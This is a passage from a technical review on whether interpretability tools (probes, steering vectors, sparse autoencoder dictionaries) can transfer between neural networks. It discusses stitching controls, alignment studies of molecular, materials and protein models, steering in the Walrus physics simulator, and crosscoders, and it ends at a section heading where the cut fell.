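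To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations that a receiver would not normally produce. In many cases the detectors could perfectly separate the activations produced by label-trained stitches from the receiver's own. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from a map that left activations unchanged, so training on labels had moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

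Something similar must happen with the colour patches. The stitch applies the same matrix at every position in the picture, so a uniform patch stays nearly uniform and can't acquire the shape of a digit. So when the receiver outputs "7", it is responding to activations unlike those of any 7.

Direct matching also needs little data and computation. Balogh and Jelasity used only 100 images, without labels, and one least-squares calculation per stitch. Their whole study took more than 1.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor because it compared tens of thousands of stitches. However, direct matching can be too strict because it counts errors even in directions that don't affect the receiver's later layers.

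It also requires both networks to process the same input. If they can't, someone has to choose which activations to pair, and arbitrary pairs can work. Smith and colleagues fitted one of their autoencoder stitches to the receiver's own activations using arbitrary pairs, and it still turned images of clothes into images of digits.

### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching can fail even with shared inputs. Their receiver was an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The sender had learned from copies of the photographs with a few coloured pixels that revealed the category, and its accuracy was barely above chance without them. When they fitted stitches on photographs with these pixels, the combined network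 agreed closely with the receiver in deep layers, even with direct matching. Both networks sort these photographs into the same ten groups, the sender by the pixels and the receiver by the objects, so matching the activations still pairs each group in the sender with the same group in the receiver.

Another method, a compromise between using labels and direct matching, fits the stitch so that the receiver's activations are right at every later layer up to the last one before the output. Errors that the later layers remove therefore count for less. The method gave higher similarity than direct matching in most comparisons, and it stayed stable in some cases where matching only the receiver's outputs did not. But on ordinary training images, the coloured pixels made its results misleading too.

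Their main proposal changes the images instead. Write *f*(*x*) for the sender's activation on image *x*, *g*(*x*) for the receiver's, and *T* for the stitch. If the sender gives two images the same activation, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*), then

*T*(*f*(*x*)) = *T*(*f*(*x′*))

whatever the stitch is. It can reproduce the receiver's activations on both images only if *g*(*x*) = *g*(*x′*). A stitch can therefore be faithful only if the receiver also ignores every difference that the sender ignores.

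Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activation is almost the same as for a real photograph. They do this for every training photograph, fit the stitch on the synthetic images, and test it on real ones. If the sender recognises only colour, the synthetic version of a red 7 has to be red but need not contain a 7. The digit network's activation for that image will then not be that of a 7, so the stitch gets no examples that link red to 7.

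With synthetic images, agreement between the pixel-reading sender and the ordinary receiver fell to chance. Agreement also declined in a sensible order, from the receiver stitched to itself, to a copy with another random start, to a network trained without labels, and finally to the pixel reader. Another test added telltale pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitches, however they were fitted, learned to exploit these pixels, while stitches fitted on synthetic images mostly did not. Ordinary classifiers and ones trained to withstand adversarial examples (tiny changes to an image meant to cause errors) had looked similar in earlier stitching work, but this method also found differences between them.

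The method needs a new set of synthetic images for every sender and every depth. It does not help if the stitch is trained on labels, because the label stays the same when the image changes. It can also miss real similarity, as when a stitch fitted to the receiver's outputs failed to reconnect one large vision transformer to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no known true similarity to check any of these measures against.

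The method would be much harder to apply to a language model and a molecular model, because words and atoms can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, and the receiving model would have to process the sending model's inputs.

### Controls for a transferred tool

Four controls help distinguish a correspondence that exists between two models from one that the fit created. Each control repeats the transfer with one change.

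| Control | What to change | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Noise sender | Replace the source model's activations with random clusters, one per concept | If the transfer still works, it needs only separable groups |
| Untrained network | Give the source model random weights | If the transfer still works, the source model's training contributes nothing to it |
| Shuffled pairs | Fit the map with the wrong partners | If the transfer still works, the correct pairing is irrelevant to the score |
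| Held-out concepts | Test on concepts that were absent from the fitting data | If the transfer fails, the map may only have memorised its pairs |

Testing an untrained sender would have revealed the problem with the colour-patch experiment. Smith and colleagues found that an untrained sender also reached 100%, because random layers still keep plain colours apart. On harder inputs, an untrained sender may fail simply because it doesn't separate the classes. If a trained sender then succeeds, training has made the classes separable, but the receiver may still separate its own classes by entirely different features. The control is still worth running. Murphy and Brostow found that J-lens vectors from image networks trained without labels overlapped less with those of language models than vectors from random layers did.

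Holding out concepts is a stricter test than holding out inputs. The colour stitch scored 100% on patches it had not been trained on because new reds fall into the same cluster as old ones. Suppose the small example has a fourth, held-out cluster, at (1, 1) in the sender and (5, 6) in the receiver. The first map correctly sends this cluster to (5, 6), but the second sends it to (−1, 6). Four of the six pairings fail this test, although all six fit the original three clusters perfectly.

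Maps fitted on shuffled pairs therefore also need to be tested on held-out concepts. A flexible map can succeed on the concepts used to fit it however they are paired, as the experiment with shifted labels showed. For example, Murphy and Brostow's fitting sets contain at most 588 category names, and an affine map from a space with 587 or more dimensions can usually fit that many exactly, whatever the pairing. Their evidence comes from the held-out names, on which only rotations fitted on the correct pairs had a clear effect.

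Holding out concepts is harder when a tool distinguishes only two classes, such as true and false statements. Smith and colleagues connected two clusters of noise to an ImageNet classifier with 100% accuracy after a single pass through the data. If a map is fitted using truth labels, a truth probe that works in the other model is therefore almost no evidence that the two models share a concept. Sadeghi and Becker's maps avoid this problem because they were fitted without such labels.

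## How alike are models of molecules, materials and proteins?

Training can make a stitch connect two networks even if they have nothing in common. Alignment scores avoid this problem because they compare how two models arrange the same inputs, without training a connection. Several groups have used these scores to test whether scientific models represent matter in similar ways, but none of these studies transferred a probe, steering vector or dictionary between models.

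*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, with 59 models and five datasets.

### What the models take in and predict

| Kind of model | Examples | Input | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potential | MACE, Orb, UMA | The element and position of every atom | The energy of the structure and the force on each atom |
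| Chemical string model | MoLFormer, ChemBERTa | A molecule written as a line of symbols | Missing symbols |
| Protein sequence model | ESM2 | A protein's chain of amino acids | Missing amino acids |
| Protein structure model | ProteinMPNN, ESM-IF1 | The folded shape of a protein | A chain of amino acids that would fold into that shape |
| Language model | Qwen3, GPT OSS | Text | The next token |

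Interatomic potentials are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations and serve as fast substitutes for them. Some, including MACE, are equivariant, so rotating the input rotates the predicted forces in the same way. Orb V3 does not guarantee this. It comes in a conservative version, which derives the forces from the energy, and a direct version, which predicts them separately.

Most of the string models use SMILES, a notation that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. The string doesn't include the atoms' positions in space.

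The number 59 somewhat overstates the variety, because it includes a random baseline, many versions of the same few potentials, and three language models, each counted three times with different prompts.

Edamadaka and colleagues ran up to 50,000 structures from each dataset through the models and took the activations from the last layer before the output. If a model had one activation per atom, they averaged these over the atoms. Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts a pair of inputs only if the second is among the 25 nearest neighbours of the first in both models.

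### Agreement within and across kinds of input

The QM9 dataset contains about 134,000 small molecules, each with a string and atomic coordinates, so string models and interatomic potentials can process the same molecule. Edamadaka and colleagues present the alignment scores as heat maps and describe them mainly by comparison. Interatomic potentials aligned strongly with each other, and so did string models. Alignment between the two groups was weaker, but still above the highest value Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models.

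That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the two kinds of model receive nearly the same information in different formats. A SMILES string leaves out only the molecule's geometry, whereas a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Edamadaka and colleagues note that the QM9 molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the atoms and bonds largely determine the geometry too.

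Some of the agreement could also come from chemical formulas alone. QM9 molecules have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, so a model that encoded little more than the number of atoms of each element would still place many similar molecules together. Edamadaka and colleagues subtracted the part of the energy predictions that a linear function of these counts could explain before comparing them across models, but they did not make a similar correction to the activations. Comparing each model with a list of element counts would show how much of the alignment the counts leave unexplained.

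Protein sequence and structure models aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best pairings of string models and potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues relate this to evidence that large sequence models learn how proteins fold. Shi and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility. A protein's 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 are the closest 0.05%, and they may be mostly homologs, proteins descended from a common ancestor. Because close homologs have similar sequences and similar shapes, a sequence model could agree with a structure model about neighbours just by grouping similar sequences, without encoding anything about folding. Shi and colleagues propose comparing every model with a reference based only on how much of their sequence two proteins share.

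The protein models are also not all independent. ProstT5 and ESM3 each appear twice, once with sequences as input and once with structures, and both learned from sequences and structures together. High alignment between the same model's results on the two inputs would be weak evidence that separately trained models align. Comparing ESM2 with ProteinMPNN is a better test because each learned from only one kind of input.

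### Accuracy and training data

Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on 1,000 materials from the OMat24 dataset, potentials with smaller energy errors were more similar to UMA Medium, the most accurate model. They infer that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

Shared training data could produce the same trend. UMA was trained partly on OMat24, so other models trained on OMat24 may resemble it for that reason, and they should also predict OMat24 energies well. Shared data can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appears among models from one family that differ mainly in size. But some agreement is unavoidable this close to the output, because every accurate model has to encode the energy there.

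On QM9, too, more accurate models were more similar to the best model, except for MACE-OFF, which predicted energies well but was not much like the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MACE-OFF's representation suits small molecules but generalises poorly, since Orb V3 does much better on a more varied set of molecules. However, the difference could also come from training data, because MACE-OFF was trained on molecules and most of the other potentials on materials.

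Shi and colleagues object that Edamadaka and colleagues did not calibrate these scores against shuffled inputs, so a rise in the chance-level score could explain part of the trend. They suggest repeating the analysis with CKA and neighbour overlap, whose chance levels can be predicted from each model separately.

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *THE PLATONIC UNIVERSE*, made a calibrated comparison of eleven families of models, most of which had learned from ordinary photographs, by giving them images and spectra of galaxies. They trained linear probes to predict each galaxy's mass, redshift (a measure of distance) and rate of star formation. Models with more accurate probes placed more of the same galaxies near each other, even when one model received images and the other spectra. Calibrated CKA did not track probe accuracy. So a link between performance and similarity can survive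 calibration, at least when similarity is measured by neighbourhoods, but this remains untested for interatomic potentials.

The evidence that training data matter more than architecture is more direct. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to EquiformerV2, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data, than to an eSEN model trained on a different collection of materials. MACE-OFF was also far from MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but was trained on materials.

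### When models agree because they all miss the same things

That pattern holds for inputs like those in the training data. To study unfamiliar inputs, Edamadaka and colleagues used OMol25, whose molecules are mostly larger and more complex than those in QM9. Most of the potentials were trained only on materials, though UMA was also trained on OMol25.

They compared the models by information imbalance. For each of *N* inputs, one finds its nearest neighbour in model A and looks up that neighbour's rank in model B, where 1 is the closest:

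imbalance from A to B = (2/*N*) × average rank in B

With 1,000 inputs, the imbalance is 0.01 if an input's nearest neighbour in model A is, on average, its fifth closest in model B. If the models are unrelated, the average rank is about 500 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A, which reveals cases where one model encodes everything the other does and more.

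| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Encode different information from each other | Encode nearly the same information |
| Models cluster mainly by | Training data | Architecture |
| Interpretation by Edamadaka and colleagues | Each weak model has its own poor solution | Nearly all models lack the same important features |

High similarity on OMol25 is therefore a bad sign, and it would not help anyone transfer a tool. For example, if two models encode only the size of an unfamiliar molecule, their representations can be similar, but neither contains the information that a probe for acidity needs.

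| Molecule | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Small acid | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Small non-acid | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Large acid | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Large non-acid | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

CKA between D and E is 1, and a quarter turn maps one model's activations exactly onto the other's. But acids and non-acids of the same size have identical activations, so no probe for acidity can work in either model. The native probe performs at chance, so retention is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Networks A and C from the shapes-and-colours example show the opposite, a lower CKA but perfect transfer.

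Real models are less extreme. Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe how they vary. It was about 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25, so the activations for unfamiliar molecules did not collapse onto a few directions. The agreement is also mostly coarse. Distance correlation, which uses the distances between all inputs, was higher on OMol25, while CKNNA, which uses only close neighbours, was higher on OMat24.

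The claim that important features are missing rests partly on energy errors, which were larger on OMol25 for the Orb V3 model shown. But a model's output layer can fail on new inputs even if its activations still encode the answer. The correctness probe failed on HaluEval for this reason, since a refitted probe worked almost perfectly. OMol25 includes calculated energies, charges and dipole moments, so one could train native probes for them. If those probes also failed, the features would be missing, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

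QM9 raises the same problem. Edamadaka and colleagues used distance correlation to relate similarity to accuracy on QM9 because, they say, its molecules are unfamiliar to the materials models. But the same kind of score was high on OMol25, where they think the models lack information. They write in their abstract that models trained on different datasets represent small molecules very similarly, but later report that, as measured by information imbalance, such models often encode unrelated information on QM9.

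### A conflict over Orb and MACE

*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) reports a different result for some of the same models. Li and Walsh compared seven potentials using 282,847 atoms from 27,136 crystals. They put all the models in one space using relative representations, with 100 atoms as anchors.

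After the best rotation, the three MACE models trained on the same data had a similarity above 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models. Overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, so every pair shared less than about 55% of each list. Overlap between the Orb V3 models and the equivariant models was close to zero. Edamadaka and colleagues had also found weak alignment for the direct version of Orb, but strong alignment between the conservative version and MACE.

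| | Edamadaka and colleagues | Li and Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Small molecules | Crystals |
| What each activation describes | A whole structure, averaged over its atoms | A single atom |
| Space | The models' own activations | Similarities to 100 anchors |
| Local score | CKNNA | Neighbour overlap |
| Conservative Orb V3 and MACE | Strongly aligned | Almost no overlap |

Shi and colleagues list these differences as possible causes, but say it is unclear whether Li and Walsh computed neighbours before or after the projection onto anchors. The 2025 preprint reports that overlap was much higher in the original spaces, so at least part of the conflict seems to come from the projection. MACE has 128 numbers per activation and Orb has 256, so 100 anchors cannot preserve all the directions in either. Li and Walsh also chose the anchor atoms to cover the space of one MACE model, and these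 atoms may cover Orb's space less well.

Averaging over atoms may explain some of the rest. Many atoms in a crystal have surroundings that differ only in orientation. An equivariant model can give such atoms the same activation, which makes them each other's nearest neighbours. Li and Walsh found that Orb's activations change when the crystal rotates, so Orb separates these atoms. Averaging over a whole structure hides these differences. Computing both scores on the same structures, with and without averaging and anchors, would show which factor matters most.

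Li and Walsh also report something close to a comparison of steering vectors. In the shared space, they subtracted the vector for one crystal form of titanium dioxide from the vector for another. MACE-large's difference vector had cosines of 0.14 to 0.47 with those of the other six models. For the vector of a whole material, a sodium-based oxide, the cosines were 0.54 to 0.87. Two models can thus have roughly similar vectors for a material but different directions from one form of it to another. This comparison covers only one pair of crystals, and a steering vector can work despite a low cosine with the native one, as Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment vectors did.

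In Li and Walsh's paper, "stitching" means arithmetic on vectors from different models, without passing activations from one network into another. They represented a chemical reaction as the products' vector minus the reactants' vectors, then took the products from one model and the reactants from MACE-large. For the conservative Orb model, this raised the cosine with MACE-large's own reaction vector from 0.48 to 0.82. But both vectors then contain the same reactant terms from MACE-large, so some increase is unsurprising. Kakar, in the Imperial College London article *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, writes that the shared space allows knowledge to move between models, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

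*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) measures how well the features of one potential can reconstruct those of another. This measure is more relevant to transferring tools, because a map between models must also reconstruct one model's features from another's.

### Language models that read chemical strings

Edamadaka and colleagues also gave QM9 molecules to three general language models: Qwen3, GPT OSS and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek R1. When given SMILES strings, the language models aligned strongly with the chemical string models. They aligned with interatomic potentials about as well as the string models did.

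This agreement is between models with related training data. The study lists the language models' data only as "Internet", and the web contains chemistry textbooks, papers and databases full of SMILES strings. When Edamadaka and colleagues had Qwen3 continue from one of the strings, it generated a correct explanation of what SMILES stands for and an atom-by-atom description of the string. Three of the chemical string models, MoLFormer, ChemBERTa and ChemGPT, were trained at least partly on PubChem, a public database, and some of the same strings may well have been in the language models' data.

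The results for atomic coordinates support this explanation. When the same language models received a list of elements and positions instead of a SMILES string, their representations were close to noise. In Edamadaka and colleagues' printed example, Qwen3 mistook the molecule's formula for a faulty SMILES string and counted nine carbon atoms in a list that contains seven. The coordinates describe the molecule at least as fully as the string does, but explanations of SMILES are far more common on the web than discussions of raw coordinates. Long lists of decimals are also hard for language models, so unfamiliarity with the format may not be the only reason.

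Even the alignment on strings lacks a comparison with an untrained language model. Longer SMILES strings usually describe larger molecules, and their letters identify the elements. Random layers might preserve enough of this information to agree somewhat with any chemical model. The language models' activations on QM9 also had a much higher intrinsic dimension than the chemical models' activations, so much of their variation may have no counterpart in a chemical model. A probe that relied on such variation would not work after a transfer.

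### Protein names and protein shapes

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the language model Qwen3-14B with ESM3, a model of protein structure. They asked Qwen3-14B for a biologically relevant description of each of 1,024 proteins from the UniProt database. They then averaged its activations over the generated text and used CKA to compare them with ESM3's activations on the proteins' structures. Combining activations from the beginning, middle and end of the text gave higher alignment than using any one part.

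The prompt contained the protein's name, not its sequence. Biologists often name proteins after their family or function, and proteins in one family tend to have similar shapes. The language model could therefore group the proteins correctly by using what people have written about them, or even by grouping similar names. People's knowledge of the proteins could thus make its groupings resemble ESM3's, even though ESM3 never had to process those names.

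Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging can confound alignment scores between unrelated sets of representations, which they examined by shuffling images and captions. Doing the same check on proteins, preferably by shuffling only within families, would show whether the language model encodes anything about a protein's shape beyond what its family implies.

### Protein models and the human brain

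This agreement would mean little if any two large transformers looked alike regardless of their training data. A control in a brain study is evidence against that. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used brain scans of six adults reading 243 sentences. For each model, Parra fitted a ridge regression to predict brain activity from the model's activations and tested it on held-out sentences. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by 0.32, an estimate of the highest correlation that noise in the scans allows.

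| Model | Training data | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, the best text model | Text | 0.65 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, the weakest text model in the comparison | Text | 0.23 |
| Two ESM2 models and ProtBert | Protein sequences | 0.03 or less |

The protein models, like XLM-RoBERTa, are transformers trained to fill in missing parts of a sequence. A similar architecture and training task are therefore not enough for a model to predict brain activity, even with a fitted linear map.

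But the protein models may have scored near zero partly because they couldn't process the English words at all, so the control doesn't show that they have nothing in common with language models. Their vocabularies consist mainly of letters for amino acids, and Parra doesn't explain how he converted English sentences into them. If a sentence became a meaningless chain of amino acids or a row of unknown symbols, the models would have scored badly whatever they had learned. Parra also cites Pasquiou and colleagues, who found that even untrained language models predict some brain activity, so a lack of language training may not fully explain the near-zero scores.

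## Concept vectors and dictionaries inside physics and protein models

Researchers have built steering vectors in models of physical simulations and dictionaries in protein models to learn what alignment scores don't show: which concepts these models represent and whether those concepts can be used to steer them. These native tools are the standard for judging any tool transferred from a text model.

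### A direction for vortices

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for steering vectors in Walrus, a transformer that takes the recent frames of a simulation and predicts how the next frame will differ. Walrus was trained on The Well, a collection of simulations that includes fluids, supernovae, sound waves and biological systems. There was less reason to expect directions for concepts that people have named in Walrus than in a language model, because people express those concepts in the text they write, while simulations contain no words.

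Fear and colleagues began with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and either stay smooth or roll up into vortices. They ran simulations of both kinds through Walrus, with 18 combinations of physical parameters for the vortex group and 10 for the smooth group, and recorded the activations in the last block before the output. After standardising the activations, they subtracted one average from the other:

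Δᵢ = μᵢ − νᵢ

Here μᵢ is the average with vortices, νᵢ is the average without them, and *i* is a position in space and time. Walrus has a separate activation for each position, so the result is an array of vectors. Averaging the array over all positions gives a single vector, which is closer to a steering vector in a language model. Steering adds the array or the vector to the activations, scaled by a constant α that sets the strength, and then restores the activations' original length.

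Subtracting the array from a flow with two vortices smoothed it out. This result is ambiguous because Walrus predicts changes, so the edit may just have stopped the flow from changing. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the array to a smooth flow. Weak additions produced slight swirls, and well-formed vortices appeared at an α of about 0.4 to 0.5.

But the array also records where the vortices usually were, so adding it may partly just reproduce that layout. The averaged vector has no layout to reproduce, and adding it still produced a vortex, though a smaller and less well-formed one, even with α at 0.7 instead of 0.2. Its side effects were more sensible, however. A flow with less rotation should have a flatter pressure field, but subtracting the array turned the pressure field upside down, which did not happen with the averaged vector.

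The same method gave two other directions. One, from simulations with high and low diffusion, blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids. The other, from physically identical simulations sampled at every frame or every second frame, made the vortex form earlier or later.

### The same vectors in other physical systems

Fear and colleagues then applied the averaged shear-flow vectors to three other physical systems. The source and target are the same model, Walrus, so this transfer needs no map between models.

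| Physical system | Vector added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger, but the pressure field changes drastically |
| Gases with shock waves | Vortex | More and larger swirls, especially along the shock fronts |
| Gases with shock waves | Speed | Shock fronts move faster, and some new swirls appear |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Small travelling patterns turn into spirals |

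Subtracting the vectors mostly had the opposite effects. With the full array, however, adding and subtracting both increased convection in the heated fluid, evidently because the layout of the vortices in shear flow interfered.

The chemical result is the most surprising, because that system has no fluid to rotate. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of spiralling. But the same chemical system forms spirals under other parameter settings, and The Well includes such simulations, so the vector may only have pushed Walrus from one learned pattern to another. Adding random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, but the paper reports no such test.

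The evidence also consists of pictures. Fear and colleagues could have calculated vorticity, the local rate of rotation, from the velocity fields, but they don't report it. Unless the native vector's effect is measured, nobody can calculate how much of it a transferred vector retains.

Steering often failed when a smooth flow was far from forming vortices. It took a very large α to produce one, if it worked at all, and at that strength the velocity and pressure fields were badly distorted. Fear and colleagues consider it an open question whether steered simulations are physically realistic. They edited the last block, so little of the network remained to compute the edit's effects within a single frame. Any realistic development must come from later frames, when Walrus processes its own altered output.

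*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) took directions from probes for physical plausibility in VideoMAE, a video model, and added them to the model's activations. This shifted the model's internal representation of physics either way, but the paper did not turn the steered activations into video, which it leaves to future work. It also reports that the directions for physics and motion are at right angles, and that the directions for two physical principles are 86° apart. These angles are weak evidence that the model separates the concepts, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are usually within four degrees of perpendicular.

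### Matching protein features to database labels

Protein models are easier to check because biologists have labelled many proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained a dictionary of 10,240 features for each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model with 320 numbers per activation. It compared the features with 433 kinds of label from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt database. The labels mark parts of a protein such as binding sites and domains (sections with their own structure or function).

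They scored each pair of feature and label by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activating amino acids that have the label. Recall is the share of labelled domains in which the feature is active at least once. For example, one feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else, which gives it an F1 of 1. If recall counted every amino acid instead, it would be 0.011 and the F1 would be about 0.02, because these domains are hundreds of amino acids long. A feature can therefore score highly by detecting a domain without marking where it begins and ends.

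Simon and Zou counted a feature or neuron as matching a label if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer, about a quarter, matched a label, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. The matching features covered up to 143 of the 433 labels. These matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, because when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, no feature matched any of the labels, though hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid.

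The share of features that match a known property depends heavily on the criterion for a match. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, trained dictionaries of the same size on the same model. For each feature, they trained a classifier that used 44 measurements, mostly of the protein's local shape, to predict where the feature is active. They also tested the features against database labels, common sequence patterns and position in the protein.

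| Criterion | Share of features, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot label (Simon and Zou) | Up to 25% |
| Some annotation does significantly better than chance (Setlur and colleagues) | 87% to 95% |
| Local shape predicts activity with a score above 0.3 | 4% to 17% |
| Local shape predicts activity with a score above 0.6 | 1% to 6% |

The scores in the last two rows are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Random guessing would score about 0.01, because a feature is typically active on about 1% of a protein's amino acids. So a feature can pass the significance test even if local shape predicts its activity poorly. Most of the protein structures were predictions by AlphaFold, another neural network, which Setlur and colleagues acknowledge may make the test partly circular.

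A feature can match a label without the model using it. Simon and Zou tested whether a model uses features that respond to glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. Strengthening some of these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features that respond to any glycine affected predictions only at the same position. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements of protein function. When a mutation silences a labelled feature at more positions, the protein tends to lose more function, although the dictionary was not trained on these measurements.

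### Features that match nothing

Some features seem inaccurate because the database is incomplete. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a short pattern called a Nudix box. It was strongly active on one protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. *RumiFold* (2026), which connects a language model to a protein model, therefore describes the label scores of its dictionaries as lower bounds.

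Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features, using a few dozen proteins per feature with their database information and the feature's activity on each. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's activity on other proteins, and the median correlation with the true activity was 0.72. But Claude could also see the database information for the new proteins, so the test favours features related to what biologists have already recorded.

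According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in a dictionary for a much larger protein model. But a language model can write a description for any feature, so complete coverage means little unless someone tests the descriptions.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tries another approach on two models of gene activity in single cells, grouping features that are active together. In these models, 41% to 55% of features have no annotation, and at least 95% of those share a group with annotated features. But only 6 to 12 groups contain nearly all the features, so almost any feature would share a group with an annotated one. The paper concludes only that most of the unannotated features are probably not random noise.

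### One dictionary for several models

Chen and colleagues rewrote a finished dictionary for a second model through an affine map. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by computing one list of feature strengths from the activations of all the models together. For models A and B, it minimizes

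‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*(‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖)

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding each model's activation, and the third keeps most strengths *fᵢ* at zero. Every feature has a separate direction in each model, so the models share the list of features but not the directions. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains, researchers usually decide whether a feature is shared by comparing the lengths of these directions:

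share of A = ‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ / (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖)

A value near 1/2 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does. This measure can be wrong in either direction. The same paper says that training favours shared features because they reduce the error in both models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that the penalty on feature strengths can also make shared features look specific to one model. *ChronoLens* (2026) trains a control crosscoder on data without systematic differences, and accepts the real one's results only if it finds at least twice as many specific features as the control.

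*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on three image models trained on different data. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP from images with text, and a vision transformer from labelled ImageNet photographs. At each training step, the method computes feature strengths from one randomly chosen model's activations and uses them to rebuild the activations of all three. All three models must process the same photographs, which here came from ImageNet.

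Of the 6,144 features, over 1,000 were active about equally often in all three models. Many others were active mainly in two of the models, and few were active almost entirely in one. Because two models can use a feature equally often but on different photographs, Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature active in one model was active in both others at the same place in a photograph. The figures were 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the vision transformer and 34% for SigLIP, but they were much higher for the most important features. Some features found only in DINOv2 responded to perspective lines and tilted views, and a dictionary carried over from either of the other models would probably lack them.

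Only 23% to 38% of the joint features had a close match in a dictionary trained separately on one of the models. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training can find concepts that separate training misses. However, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same model and data can overlap about as little, so much of this mismatch could be due to chance.

Language models agree more closely. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. It explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. Most features served all four models about equally. For the same piece of text, the four models had 59 of their 128 strongest features in common. The features' effects on the models' outputs were less alike, with an average correlation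 of 0.48 between models. Part of the agreement also comes from the training method, which rewards features from one model that can rebuild the activations of another.

Ognev and colleagues could add a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, keeping the shared features and their descriptions fixed. For held-out models, the shared dictionary explained 97% to 98% as much variance as a separate dictionary. Adding a model still requires running the same text through it and the old models. A model of molecules usually cannot process that text, so a joint dictionary would need bridge data linking text to molecules.

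Pairing can also create shared features where the models have nothing in common. Suppose we train a crosscoder on Smith and colleagues' networks for colours and digits, and always pair a red patch with an image of a 7. A limit on the number of active features favours using one feature to represent "red" in the first network and "7" in the second. That feature would look perfectly shared, although neither network has learned anything about the other's subject.

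### From text models to scientific models

A limited literature search found no published work that transfers a probe, steering vector or dictionary from a text model to a model of physics or molecules, though such work may exist.

The closest experiment found is Murphy and Brostow's transfer of word vectors into image classifiers, whose categories already had English names. *RumiFold* combines text and proteins in one system, but its dictionaries come from that system, and the vectors in Walrus come from Walrus. If someone did transfer a vector for "vortex" from a language model into Walrus, the fair comparison would be with Fear and colleagues' averaged vector, since a vector from text has no spatial layout.

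## Paired data as a hidden source of human knowledge

Bridge data pair molecules with texts to connect a language model to a molecular model. People wrote most of these texts, and they described more than the molecules' structure. A probe transferred to a molecular model using these pairs may therefore work because of what the writers knew, even if the model learned none of this from molecules.

### What a description adds to a structure

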